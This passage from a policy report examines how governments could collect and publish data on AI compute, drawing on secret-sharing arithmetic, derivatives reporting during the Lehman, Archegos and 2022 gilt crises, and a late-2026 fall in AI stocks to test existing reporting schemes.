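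International totals raise the same difficulty. The paper *Rounding methods for protecting EU aggregates* explains that national offices send their confidential figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, along with the reason for not publishing them. Eurostat can then calculate a complete European total. If only one country's figure is unpublished, readers could recover it by subtracting all the others from the total. Rounding the total prevents this but can distort growth. Rounded to the nearest 50,000, the invented market's stock of 170,000 becomes 150,000. If the stock rose to 176,000, the published number would jump to 200,000, so growth of 3.5% would look like growth of 33%.

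No threshold suits every case. The British Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) allows different solutions for different datasets, after a detailed risk assessment. For compute, an agency should at least count corporate groups instead of sites or subsidiaries, because a total from three contributors with the same parent still discloses one company's figures. It could also ask the companies for consent, or wait a year before publishing, by which time the purchases matter less to competitors.

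All these rules limit only what an agency publishes, so its own officials can still see that A bought 60,000 chips, L used 100,000, and B had 10,000 to spare. When few companies report, a government therefore has good reason to limit what it publishes but little reason to collect less data.

### Adding up encrypted reports

Companies may not trust the agency either, given the breaches of government data that SIIA cited in 2024. Cryptography makes it possible to calculate a total without anyone seeing the individual reports. In one simple version, each company splits its figure into three random-looking pieces and sends each piece to a different office. The last three digits of the pieces' sum give the company's figure, so a sum of 1,060 means 60. The table shows the year's purchases in thousands of chips.

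| | True figure | Piece for office 1 | Piece for office 2 | Piece for office 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 512 | 731 | 817 |
| C | 30 | 204 | 655 | 171 |
| L | 10 | 389 | 48 | 573 |
| Sum, ignoring thousands | 100 | 105 | 434 | 561 |

Each office adds the pieces it received and announces only the sum. The three sums come to 1,100, which counts as 100, the correct total. No office has learned any company's purchases, and even two offices working together could not calculate them. All three together could, so they need to be independent of one another. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer add numbers while they are still encrypted. Whoever holds the key then decrypts only the result.

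Neither method solves the problem of having few reporters. Once the offices announce 100,000, C can still subtract its own 30,000. Encryption protects the figures while the offices compute the total, and the p% rule protects them after its release, so a market with three owners needs both. The offices could combine them by running the p% test on the encrypted figures and releasing the total only if it passes. This requires a more complicated calculation than addition but is possible in principle.

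Errors are a more serious objection. The consultants found the impossible values in the European data-centre database by looking at individual reports. If L typed 10,000 into a form that asked for thousands of chips, the encrypted total would be wrong, and nobody could see whose report had caused it. The system could reject any number outside a set range, or compare this year's encrypted report with last year's, but the designers would have to think of each check in advance. A false number within the normal range, such as A reporting 45 instead of 60, would pass and be included in the total.

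Double counting causes a similar problem. Adding up the totals available to each company gives 310,000 whether or not the reports are encrypted. To remove the overlap, the system would have to match both parties' reports of every lease without revealing them, perhaps with the private set intersection that Egan and Heim suggested for cloud providers. It could then report how many leases did not match, but officials would need to see the reports behind a mismatch to find out who was wrong.

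A national regulator with the legal power to demand inventories therefore gains little from a system that prevents it from seeing them. It could not question A about a missing 15,000 chips, and allowing such questions is a large part of what the reports are for. A secure database that only a few people can access would address most of the companies' concerns with fewer drawbacks.

The case for an encrypted calculation is stronger between governments. Two countries might be willing to contribute to a joint total but not to give each other a list of their companies' clusters. Each could check its own companies' reports and then enter the results into the calculation. With only two countries, each could learn the other's national total by subtracting its own figure from the joint total, but not the figures for individual companies. To discourage cheating, each government could give the other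 a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. Inspectors who later visited a site could ask to see its entry and confirm that it was the one the government had originally used.

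## How derivatives reporting performed in 2008, 2021 and 2022

Financial regulators have long added up confidential reports from competing firms, and three crises have tested how useful the totals are. The reports cover derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a company repays its debts. Two firms can agree a derivative in private, so outsiders may not know it exists. Firms report these contracts to central databases called trade repositories. American and European lawmakers made this reporting compulsory after the 2008 financial crisis, but the industry had already built one large repository. It belonged to the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), a company that banks and brokers own and use to settle their trades.

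### Lehman Brothers in 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Many firms had bought or sold credit default swaps on it. The seller of such a swap receives regular fees and compensates the buyer if a named company defaults. Buyers don't have to own the company's debt, so nobody could work out the size of the payments from Lehman's accounts. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Three market implications of the Lehman bankruptcy* (2008), there was no hard public information at the time on how many contracts existed or how much money would have to change hands.

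Without full information, people traded rumours about the size of the losses. Marketplace's *Lehman settles credit default mess* (2008) reports fears that as much as $400 billion in swaps would fail with Lehman. On 10 October an auction valued Lehman's bonds at 8.625 cents on the dollar, so swap sellers owed the other 91.375 cents for each dollar of cover. American Banker's *Auction Sets Lehman Credit Swap Payouts* quotes a strategist at the bank BNP Paribas who thought the payments might exceed $270 billion.

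At about the same time, DTCC reported that its own database contained $72 billion of contracts on Lehman and that it expected net payments of around $6 billion. Firms paid the final amount, $5.2 billion, on 21 October. DTCC's statement after the settlement includes an intermediate figure that helps explain the difference.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rumoured exposure | $400 billion |
| Contracts on Lehman in DTCC's database | $72 billion |
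| Payments due on them at 91.375 cents on the dollar | About $66 billion |
| After cancelling opposite debts between each pair of firms | About $21 billion |
| After cancelling debts across all firms | $5.2 billion |

An example with three invented firms shows how this cancelling, or "netting", works. X has bought $100 million of cover from Y, Y has bought $100 million from Z, and Z has bought $90 million from X, for a gross total of $290 million. If the named company defaults and its bonds are worthless, X is due $100 million and owes $90 million, Y is due as much as it owes, and Z is due $90 million and owes $100 million. A single payment of $10 million from Z to X settles all three contracts. Netting between pairs of firms would not reduce the total, because no two firms have sold cover to each other. Working out the $10 million payment requires access to all three contracts, and DTCC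 had that kind of access for Lehman.

The net figure is correct only if everyone can pay. Suppose Y goes bankrupt at the same moment and its creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar. X then receives $40 million from Y but still owes Z $90 million, so it loses $50 million instead of gaining $10 million. A regulator who knew only the net total would not have foreseen this loss. The gross total of $290 million would also have been a poor warning, because only the list of contracts shows that X depends on Y.

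### What the published figure calmed

DTCC's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) claims that the disclosure calmed the financial markets, and commentary from the time offers some support. Naked Capitalism's blog post *DTCC Claims Lehman Credit Default Swap Worries Overblown* (2008) called the $6 billion estimate, if correct, the best news in some time. The day after the settlement, ForexLive's *Lehman CDS netted out to $5.2 bln* (2008) described it as one less thing to worry about, but reported that shares were still falling because investors feared a recession.

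DTCC's $72 billion figure could not have calmed most of the panic, because much of it had other causes. The Reserve Primary money market fund had lost money on Lehman's debt, and investors pulled their savings out of similar funds until the government insured them. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue. Hedge funds that had left assets with Lehman lost access to them while administrators in several countries worked out who owned what. The figure also covered only swaps that paid out if Lehman defaulted. Firms had more than 300,000 other swaps with Lehman as the buyer or seller, which they had to replace elsewhere.

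The delay also did some damage. The Bank for International Settlements found that the payments had no noticeable effect on the supply of cash, but that the earlier uncertainty had probably contributed to volatility in money markets. DTCC had run its database since November 2006, so it could have published the gross total on the day Lehman failed. It could also have given a rough upper limit for the payments without waiting for the auction. $5.2 billion was due at 91.375 cents on the dollar, so about $5.7 billion would have been due if Lehman's bonds had been worthless. Instead the public waited about four weeks, until DTCC had talked to its customers and to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

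One reason for the wait is that DTCC had not built the database for oversight. Chris Childs, a DTCC manager, recalls in the company's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* that the database's only purpose then was to process payments and transactions. After Lehman's collapse, DTCC began publishing weekly data on 4 November, giving gross and net totals for the 1,000 companies and other borrowers with the most swaps written on them. When the bank Washington Mutual defaulted, DTCC (2008) announced before the settlement that it expected net payments of about $1.3 billion.

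The database's original purpose was also a strength, because DTCC calculated real payments from these records and a firm that left an error in them could pay or receive the wrong amount. Each contract appeared once, after both sides had confirmed it. In an October 2008 statement reproduced by DerivSource (2008), DTCC criticised market surveys for counting a $10 million contract as $20 million because each party reports its own side. DTCC put the whole market at $34.8 trillion on 9 October, while the Bank for International Settlements gave $57.3 trillion for the middle of the year. Double counting is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since DTCC's own total had been about $44 trillion in April and its database did not include every contract.

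Good records can still be summarised wrongly. An article by two DTCC managers puts the gross value of contracts in eight defaults of late 2008 at $196 billion, but the amounts in its table add up to $283 billion, and the annual report gives $285 billion. All three give net payments of about $12 billion, so the $196 billion figure is probably an error. Ratios calculated from the table can also mislead, because for some defaults its payments include swaps on groups of companies but its gross values do not.

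### Archegos in 2021

In Lehman's case a total was published late, but when Archegos Capital Management failed in March 2021, nobody had calculated one. Archegos was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, which means it invested only his family's wealth. It had built up huge positions in a few companies, mostly through total return swaps. In these swaps, a bank pays the client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, and the client deposits only a fraction of their value, called the initial margin.

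The margin determines how much a client can bet. With $100 million and a margin of 20%, a client can take a position of $500 million. Credit Suisse cut Archegos's margin to 7.5% in 2019. At that rate, a client with $100 million can take a position of $1.33 billion, and a 7.5% fall in the share price wipes out the $100 million.

Archegos made similar trades with several banks. When the main shares it had bet on fell in the week of 22 March, it could not pay what it owed, and the banks sold the shares they held, which pushed prices down further. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the European Union's markets regulator, lists losses of $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse, $2.9 billion at Nomura, $0.9 billion each at Morgan Stanley and UBS, and $0.3 billion at Mitsubishi UFJ. The banks learned the full size of the positions on 25 March, the evening before the default, when Archegos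 told them on a joint call that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. Credit Suisse's exposure had been about $20 billion earlier that month, so the bank had seen roughly a sixth of the total.

American regulators had seen even less. Family offices did not have to file the confidential reports that hedge funds file, and Archegos did not have to disclose its stakes in companies because it held them through swaps. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the financial crisis, required firms to report swaps but divided the work between two agencies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission received most types, and its repositories date from 2012, according to Clarus' *Archegos, Trade Repositories and Initial Margin*. Swaps on single shares went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's *Frequently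 Asked Questions on Regulation SBSR* (2021), firms had to report new swaps of this kind from 8 November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos failed. The SEC had not registered a repository to receive them until May of that year (SEC, 2021). Bloomberg's *Archegos Exposes SEC Blind Spots, Dithering on Market Oversight* reports that SEC officials admitted to congressional aides that the agency knew little about family offices' trading.

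### Whether the reports would have helped

European rules already required banks to report these swaps. After Archegos defaulted, ESMA examined the records and found that eight European companies, belonging to six banking groups, had traded with it. The gross value of their swaps with Archegos rose by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. By 26 February, four weeks before the default, Archegos's net exposure was seven times what it had been at the end of 2020, and five shares made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. A supervisor who checked these records every week could have noticed the surge about a month before the default.

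Quarterly reporting would have missed the surge. Under the calendar that BIS proposed for AI developers in 2024, one notice would have been due on 15 January, just before the surge began, and the next on 15 April, 20 days after the default.

Archegos's exposure in ESMA's records also dropped sharply in January 2021, shortly before its real exposure soared. This happened because most of the trades ESMA could see in 2020 were with British banks, which stopped reporting to the European Union at the end of that year, when Britain left the single market. *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?* argues that finding such positions requires access to derivatives data from other countries. For example, the PRA, which supervises banks in Britain, found that Credit Suisse negotiated and monitored its Archegos swaps from the United States but booked them in British companies.

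Several risk managers doubted that the European records would have prevented the collapse. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022) points out that only supervisors could see a client's combined trades, so the banks still would not have known about them. *Archegos shows up US swaps reporting shambles* says the pending American reports would probably be of little use, because the swap data regulators already collected had serious flaws.

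Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for the bank's board, gives a better reason for doubt, because it shows that the bank had enough information to act without knowing Archegos's total positions across banks. Archegos kept breaking Credit Suisse's risk limits, and one analyst worried that it held the same shares through other banks, but his superiors did not press Archegos for details. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid $2.4 billion of spare margin back to Archegos while waiting for it to answer a request for stricter terms. The bank's risk committees used data that was four to six weeks old.

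The same investigation shows how a supervisor who knew the total could have helped. When risk staff suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion, the business side refused because this would be "pretty much asking them to move their business". Each bank was afraid that a rival would offer easier terms. A supervisor who could see all the positions could have told every bank to raise its margin requirements at the same time, so that Archegos could not have found easier terms by moving. The reports would probably have been useful, but only if an official had read them weekly, combined them across banks and countries, and had the authority to act on them.

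The SEC considered giving the banks this information directly. In December 2021 it proposed that holders of very large swap positions disclose them publicly. It later withdrew the proposal (Free Writings & Perspectives, 2025), as part of a group of proposals withdrawn on 12 June 2025 (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2025).

### The British gilt crisis of 2022

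The Bank of England did have transaction reports during the September 2022 crisis in gilts, which are British government bonds. Many pension schemes had invested in funds that borrowed against gilts, or used interest-rate swaps, to get more exposure to gilts than they could have paid for outright. When the government announced large tax cuts on 23 September without explaining how it would pay for them, gilt prices fell steeply. Lenders and swap partners demanded more collateral, the funds sold gilts to raise the money, and these sales pushed prices down further. The Bank began buying gilts on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion by 14 October.

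British rules required firms to report derivatives, and most short-term loans secured on gilts, by the next working day. The Bank of England could use these reports to see which funds had borrowed, from whom and against which bonds. Economists later used transaction records to trace how demands for collateral had led to forced sales. But only two full working days passed between the government's announcement and the Bank's intervention on Wednesday, and the records of Tuesday's trades were not due until that day.

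The Bank most needed to know how close the funds were to running out of money. That depended on how much cash and how many unpledged gilts each fund had left, and how quickly its pension schemes could send more, none of which can be learned from a report on a swap or loan. The Bank relied on the fund managers for this information. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that several managers had contacted the Bank on the evening of 27 September. They warned that, at current prices, many of their funds would probably end up owing more than they owned and might have to start winding up the next morning. Many of the funds were based in Ireland or Luxembourg, so British officials did not supervise them directly.

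Officials who oversee AI would face a similar limit. A compute report can list a developer's chips and leases, but it can't show how quickly the developer could move 50,000 chips from answering users' questions to a training run. Officials would have to ask the developer, and they would get answers faster if they already had a contact at each large company and an agreed set of questions.

### Matching two reports of one contract

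The European records that ESMA used come from a system that began in February 2014 under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation, in which both parties report every derivative. A regulator can check the two reports of a contract against each other, but only if it can match them. Many reports had no match. The two parties might label a contract with different codes, for example, or one of them might not report it.

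Unmatched reports make totals uncertain in both directions. Suppose firms sign 100 contracts worth $10 million each, or $1 billion in total, and both parties report every contract. If the regulator can match the reports for only 80 contracts, it is left with 40 unmatched reports. Counting each of these as a separate contract gives a total of $1.2 billion, while discarding them gives $800 million. The higher total is 50% larger than the lower one, even though every firm reported honestly.

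Regulators tried to solve this with two codes. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for a company, was developed internationally after Lehman's failure, when firms had struggled to work out which of its many subsidiaries they had dealt with. The unique transaction identifier is a code for a single contract that both parties are supposed to use. Both codes took years to work well, partly because the two parties had to agree who would create the transaction code and then pass it on in time. In April 2024, ten years after reporting began, the European Union introduced a stricter standard with a common file format and more detailed rules on the codes. It also raised the number of fields in a report from 129 to 203, so the two parties' reports could differ in more places.

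American rules make only one party report most swaps. That avoids duplicates, but it leaves regulators without a second report to check for errors. DTCC's approach in 2008 was better than collecting one report or two separate ones, because both firms confirmed a single record, which then determined their payments. A government could do the same for chip leases. The provider would enter the chip type, the number of chips and the dates, the customer would confirm them, and both would use the record's code on their bills. They would discover any disagreement when the customer refused to confirm or pay, rather than a year later when an official tried to combine two reports.

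### Where chips differ from swaps

A register of chips has no equivalent of the fall from $72 billion to $5.2 billion, because chips don't cancel out the way swaps do. A swap is a promise to pay, so an opposite promise can cancel it. If Z owns 1,000 H100s and leases them to Y, which rents them to X, Y's two leases offset each other, much as its two swaps did, but the 1,000 chips still exist and X is still using them.

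The contracts around the chips are much more like swaps. If Y goes bankrupt, the number of chips stays the same, but Z loses its tenant and X may lose its computing power, even if X has paid every bill. X could end up like the hedge funds that had left their assets with Lehman, particularly if its data and models are on machines in several countries with different bankruptcy laws. A government that had recorded only the total of 1,000 chips would not know whom to contact. It should also keep a list of the leases for use in a crisis, even though the leases add no capacity.

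Guarantees are the closest equivalent to credit default swaps, because the guarantor pays only if somebody else fails to. Nvidia's promise to cover certain payments on OpenAI's buildings in Ohio is an example. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a compute provider, a chip maker guarantees the loan, and an insurer agrees to reimburse the chip maker. If all three companies report their exposure, the total is $3 billion, although losses on the loan can't exceed $1 billion. A net figure would avoid this overcount but hide the chip maker's dependence on the insurer, just as the net payment of $10 million hid X's dependence on Y.

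Loans secured on chips have an advantage over Archegos's swaps because the lender can inspect the collateral. If lenders record serial numbers in a shared register, they can check whether a borrower has pledged the same chips twice. But they cannot learn from inspection how many other lenders would be selling similar chips after a default. The banks that held Archegos's shares had this problem in March 2021, and the slower sellers lost the most.

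Archegos also resembles a developer that splits its rentals among several compute providers. The providers have less reason to investigate than the banks did, because they lose no money as long as the customer pays on time, however much it rents elsewhere. As a result, only a government is likely to add up the developer's rentals across providers.

The last important difference is that derivatives positions can grow faster than stocks of installed chips. Archegos quadrupled its position in one share between 27 January and 17 March 2021, using only contracts. A company can't install chips that quickly, because it has to wait for deliveries, buildings and power, so a quarterly count of installed chips will rarely be far out of date. Rented compute can change hands much faster, as it did when Anthropic leased Colossus 1. A register of large leases would therefore need an update within days of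 each signing, even if chips were counted only quarterly.

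## The fall in AI stocks of late 2026 as a test of compute reporting

In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia's share price fell by almost half, and lenders began to doubt whether some of the companies that rent out its chips would survive. Officials who oversee AI had reason to ask what was happening to the hardware, since a failed company's cluster can pass to a new owner or user within weeks. Governments had designed their reporting schemes for ordinary times, but the deadlines and triggers indicate what officials would have learned from each one, and how soon.

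### Share prices from October to the end of November

Nvidia's shares reached a record close of $239.24 on 6 October and lost 16.3% over the next four weeks, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025*. On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, which raised fears of new limits on data centres. Two days later Nvidia fell 9.26%, its worst day since January 2025, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, as International Business Times' *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* reports.

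Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a board investigation into his personal relationships. On 17 November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier, but its shares kept falling (International Business Times, *Nvidia Stock Sinks Nearly 6% to New 52-Week Low*). *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that they lost another 14% on 20 November, which left them 47.5% below their record. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the shares rose 31.5% that day. By the morning of 25 November they had lost much of that gain (International Business Times, *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*). On 30 November *Nvidia Has Fallen 40% Before* (finanzen.at, 2026) still put the fall at more than 40%.

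Share prices are a poor guide to compute. Huang's return added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value in a day but did not increase the number of chips in data centres.

### Orders, rents and loans

By 5 November there were no reports of customers cancelling orders with Nvidia. News reports over the following weeks described delays and stricter terms more often than cancellations. CoreWeave, the largest specialised AI cloud, had $133 billion of future orders, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. Its smaller rival Nebius delayed some capacity until the second quarter of 2027 rather than cancelling it, because a site operator had withdrawn temporary power too early. A third company, IREN, expected to reach its sales target a month or two late because Microsoft had asked for a network upgrade.

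Microsoft pulled out of a British data-centre deal after power constraints delayed the site, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week* reports. A lack of power can also keep chips idle after a company has paid for them. The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* relays a report that Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in warehouses, partly because it lacks the electricity to run them. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, each billion dollars' worth is 25,000 chips. An official who compared chip deliveries with chip use might have mistaken a power shortage for weak demand.

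The evidence for a retreat is stronger among the companies that finance AI clouds. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) collects much of it, but the essay is openly gloomy about the industry and relies mostly on other people's reporting. Waters writes that Nvidia cut its commitments to AI clouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the clouds finding finance and getting the chips running. In the same quarter, Nvidia's wider commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose to $102 billion, so the cut looks more like caution about weak borrowers than a general withdrawal.

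Waters also relays a claim that lenders who had advanced 80% of a chip's value in the summer now wanted to lend only 50% to 60%. An operator with $200 million of its own could buy $1 billion of chips on the old terms, but only $400 million to $500 million on the new ones. If the claim is right, smaller AI clouds would have had to buy fewer chips even with unchanged demand from customers. Banks were also trying to reduce their existing loans. Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, mentions $800 million of data-centre loans that ING and Société Générale had tried to sell.

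CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 fell below 80 cents on the dollar in October. By 25 November, according to Waters, insuring its debt against default cost a record 13.14% of the insured amount per year, which implied a 68% chance of default within five years under one model. These prices are forecasts, and banks were still preparing a $4.5 billion loan to the company at the time. Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns* reports that in late October Musk predicted failures and mergers among more than 200 AI clouds, but his company SpaceX competes with them.

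Rental prices moved in different directions. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 35% for the H100. On 25 November the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its quotes for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). New Street Research, another research firm, thought SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to what large ones already paid, and did not see the cut as a collapse.

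Market prices give New Street some support. In the week to 28 November, the rental price of one Blackwell chip, the B200, rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of another, the B300, fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SpaceX's old quotes were therefore well above the market, and its new ones were close to it. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's claim that clusters of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected ones were getting more expensive. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, a falling average could hide rising prices for the clusters that developers need for large training runs.

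The choice of price index can affect the reported price of compute more than a month of market movements. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour to rent in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)).

### What the financial authorities looked at

The Federal Reserve published its Financial Stability Report on 13 November and included a section on data-centre borrowing for the first time. It counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven large technology companies do not record as debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). More than $1 trillion of this was signed leases that had not begun. The rest was guarantees and contracts under which a company pays for what it has reserved whether or not it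 uses it. The Federal Reserve also found that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities.

Like other totals of commitments, this one may count the same building twice, and it does not show how many chips are involved. The company figures ran only to the end of June, and the report's other data stopped on 28 October, eight days before the rout.

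Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that such opacity can make selloffs worse because investors do not know where the risk lies. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said its staff had begun to model AI scenarios, including one in which AI falls short of expectations. Canepa and Koranyi report in *Euro zone banks’ data centre exposure small but growing, ECB says* that Claudia Buch of the European Central Bank put data centres at only 1.2% to 1.3% of euro-zone banks' corporate exposures, but called for closer attention because the share was growing fast. The United States Treasury helped write the export rule of 19 November, but that rule deals with Chinese customers, not owners in financial trouble.

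Commercial banks in Asia asked the most useful questions for AI oversight. The Standard's *Banks press Southeast Asia data center clients on US chip curbs* reports that they asked data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and nearby countries who was using their chips, and that some banks updated Singapore's financial regulator on their progress. The banks asked because of the US export rule, not the fall in share prices, and they could ask only companies that borrowed from them.

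### The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025

Investors had misjudged demand for chips before. In January 2025, Nvidia lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value within days as news spread that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek needed far less computing power than its rivals. Investors reasoned that if developers could do the same work with fewer chips, they would buy fewer. Eleven months later, Portfolio's *Az Nvidia sem mindenható* (2025), a Hungarian article, noted that the scare had so far hardly affected demand. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute more than tripled during 2025.

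An official who used share prices to measure compute would have expected the number of chips to stop growing at a time when it was growing quickly. The number probably kept growing because developers who can do more with each chip find more uses for chips.

The fall in AI stocks in late 2026 may not end the way the January 2025 fall did. In January 2025 investors were unsure how many chips developers would want, and in late 2026 they were also unsure who could pay for them. A company that needs to borrow to buy chips will not buy them if it can't get a loan, however many customers it has. This is an inference from the reports on lending, and it applies mainly to AI clouds that depend on debt, since the largest technology companies can pay for much of their hardware with income from their other businesses.

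### What officials would have needed to know

Investors wanted to know what AI companies were worth. An official responsible for AI oversight would have had four other questions:

- Are buyers cancelling orders?
- Who will control the clusters of an owner that fails?
- Are large training runs stopping or moving?
- Who is buying or renting the cheap chips?

The table shows when each scheme would first have produced information about changes after 5 November. The dates are inferred from each scheme's deadlines, and the table treats rules and proposals that never took effect as if they had.

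| Scheme | Earliest information | Coverage | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| American draft rule of 2024 | 15 January (71 days), with answers to questions in mid-February (about 100 days) | American companies with the largest clusters and training runs | Purchases and runs planned for the next six months |
| Proposed American identity rule of 2024 | After a provider learned of a suitable transaction | Foreign customers of American clouds | The customer and the existence of a large training run |
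| Half-yearly cloud reports, as Avellar and Grunewald propose | January at the earliest | Large customers of compute providers | Operations used from July to December |
| American export rule of November 2026 | Probably December, since reports are monthly | Shipments to American companies in five countries | Chips shipped |
| Malaysia's disclosure plan | Depends on the final rules | Data centres in Malaysia | Chip imports and electricity use |
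| European data-centre database | 15 May 2027 (191 days) | Sites in the Union with at least 500 kilowatts of IT equipment | Energy use in the whole of 2026 |
| AI Act notification | Two weeks after a developer passes the threshold or knows it will | Large models for the European market | The model, but not where the developer trained it |
| Nvidia's accounts | About late February (110 days), if Nvidia publishes as quickly as last time | Nvidia's own sales | Revenue and commitments |
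| Rental price indexes | The next day | Deals and offers that the compiler can see | Prices, but not quantities |

The quarterly notices in the 2024 draft would have fallen on particularly unlucky dates. Companies would have filed one on 15 October, nine days after Nvidia's record close, listing everything they planned up to 15 April. During the rout, officials would have had a list of plans made near the peak.

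The January notices would have helped a little with cancelled orders. If a company had reported plans for a cluster of 120,000 H100s in October and left it out of its January notice, an official could have seen that the plans had changed. But the official couldn't have told whether the company had cancelled the cluster, postponed it by more than six months or cut it to just below the threshold. BIS would have had to ask, and wait until mid-February for the answer.

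Nvidia's accounts would have been slow too. The company published its results on 17 November, 12 days after the rout, but they covered a quarter that had ended on 25 October. Officials could learn from them that demand had been strong before the rout, and perhaps what managers expected next, but not what customers did in November.

Cloud providers could have answered the question about training runs almost at once, since they know every day who is using which part of a cluster. Under the schemes in the table, they would have had no general duty to report this quickly. The AI Act's two-week notification is the fastest official source on training, but it covers the existence of a large run and would not show when one ended.

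### Whether selling or idling a cluster triggers a report

No regulator or court has applied these schemes to a collapse, so what follows is inferred from the conditions that trigger reporting. Under the 2024 draft, the buyer of a large cluster would have had to report it, because the rule covered anyone who planned to acquire one or came into possession of one. Those words probably also cover a lender that seizes a cluster after a default. The seller would only have had to send nil reports.

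A sale could easily have escaped the rule in two ways, and the government would have lost track of chips that were still in the country. A foreign company that bought a cluster in Texas would probably not have had to report it, since the draft covered organisations formed under American law. And if an administrator had split a cluster of 120,000 H100s into twelve lots of 10,000, no buyer would have come near either reading of the threshold.

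Idling a cluster would have triggered nothing, because the owner would still have possessed it. Stopping a training run would only have meant that the run did not appear in the next notice.

The export rule of November 2026 gives better coverage of clusters abroad. An owner in Malaysia that starts renting more than 758 H100s to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if the chips don't move. But a sale between two American companies in Ohio requires no export filing, and neither does switching off a data centre in Ohio or Malaysia.

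A new operator's name would appear in the European database the following May. Because sites report annual totals, one that ran at a steady load until 5 November and then shut down for the rest of the year would report only about 16% less energy than for a full year. An official could easily mistake that drop for the effect of a mild winter or more efficient cooling. Malaysia's electricity figures could reveal an idle cluster much sooner if operators had to send them every month.

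SpaceX's H200 chips are a real example of the fourth question. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease of about 50,000 of them after the middle of 2027, and that SpaceX was already offering them to others at about $5 an hour. Waters writes as if Anthropic had decided not to renew, but CafeF notes that neither company had confirmed this. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted more capacity, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026).

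The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so a customer that rented all 50,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. But the cluster would have been just below the 2024 draft's threshold, which is 50,500 chips even on the 8-bit reading, so SpaceX would not have had to report it unless it was part of a larger network. Officials would have learned of a new American tenant only if it planned a large enough training run, and not if it split the work into smaller runs or ran finished models.

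Leases can also end faster than quarterly reports arrive. TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete* reports that Anthropic and Google can each leave their agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. If a customer gave notice on 16 January, the day after a filing date, its lease would end on 16 April, the day after the next one. Even if the quarterly notices had named tenants, officials might have learned of the change only one day before the chips became available.

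### When a reseller fails

In the invented market, a correct total of owned chips can reveal little about a failure. Reseller B leases 60,000 chips from A and rents 50,000 of them to the laboratory L. If B fails, A takes back all 60,000, and L loses the 50,000 it rented from B. L still has 20,000 chips of its own and the 30,000 it rents from C.

| Measure | Before B fails | A leaves the chips idle | A rents 50,000 to L directly |
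|---|---|---|---|
| Owned stock | 170,000 | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| Chips that L can use | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips in use in the whole market | 140,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 |
| Idle chips | 30,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Sum of chips at each company's disposal | 310,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |

The number of chips owned stays at 170,000 throughout, although the largest user loses half of its compute in the second case. The sum of chips at each company's disposal falls in that case, but it also falls in the third, where L gets everything back. A fall in that sum therefore indicates a broken chain of leases, but the sum is a poor measure of how much anybody can compute. Officials would need the users' reports to distinguish the two cases, and would need them within days if they wanted to know whether L's work had stopped.

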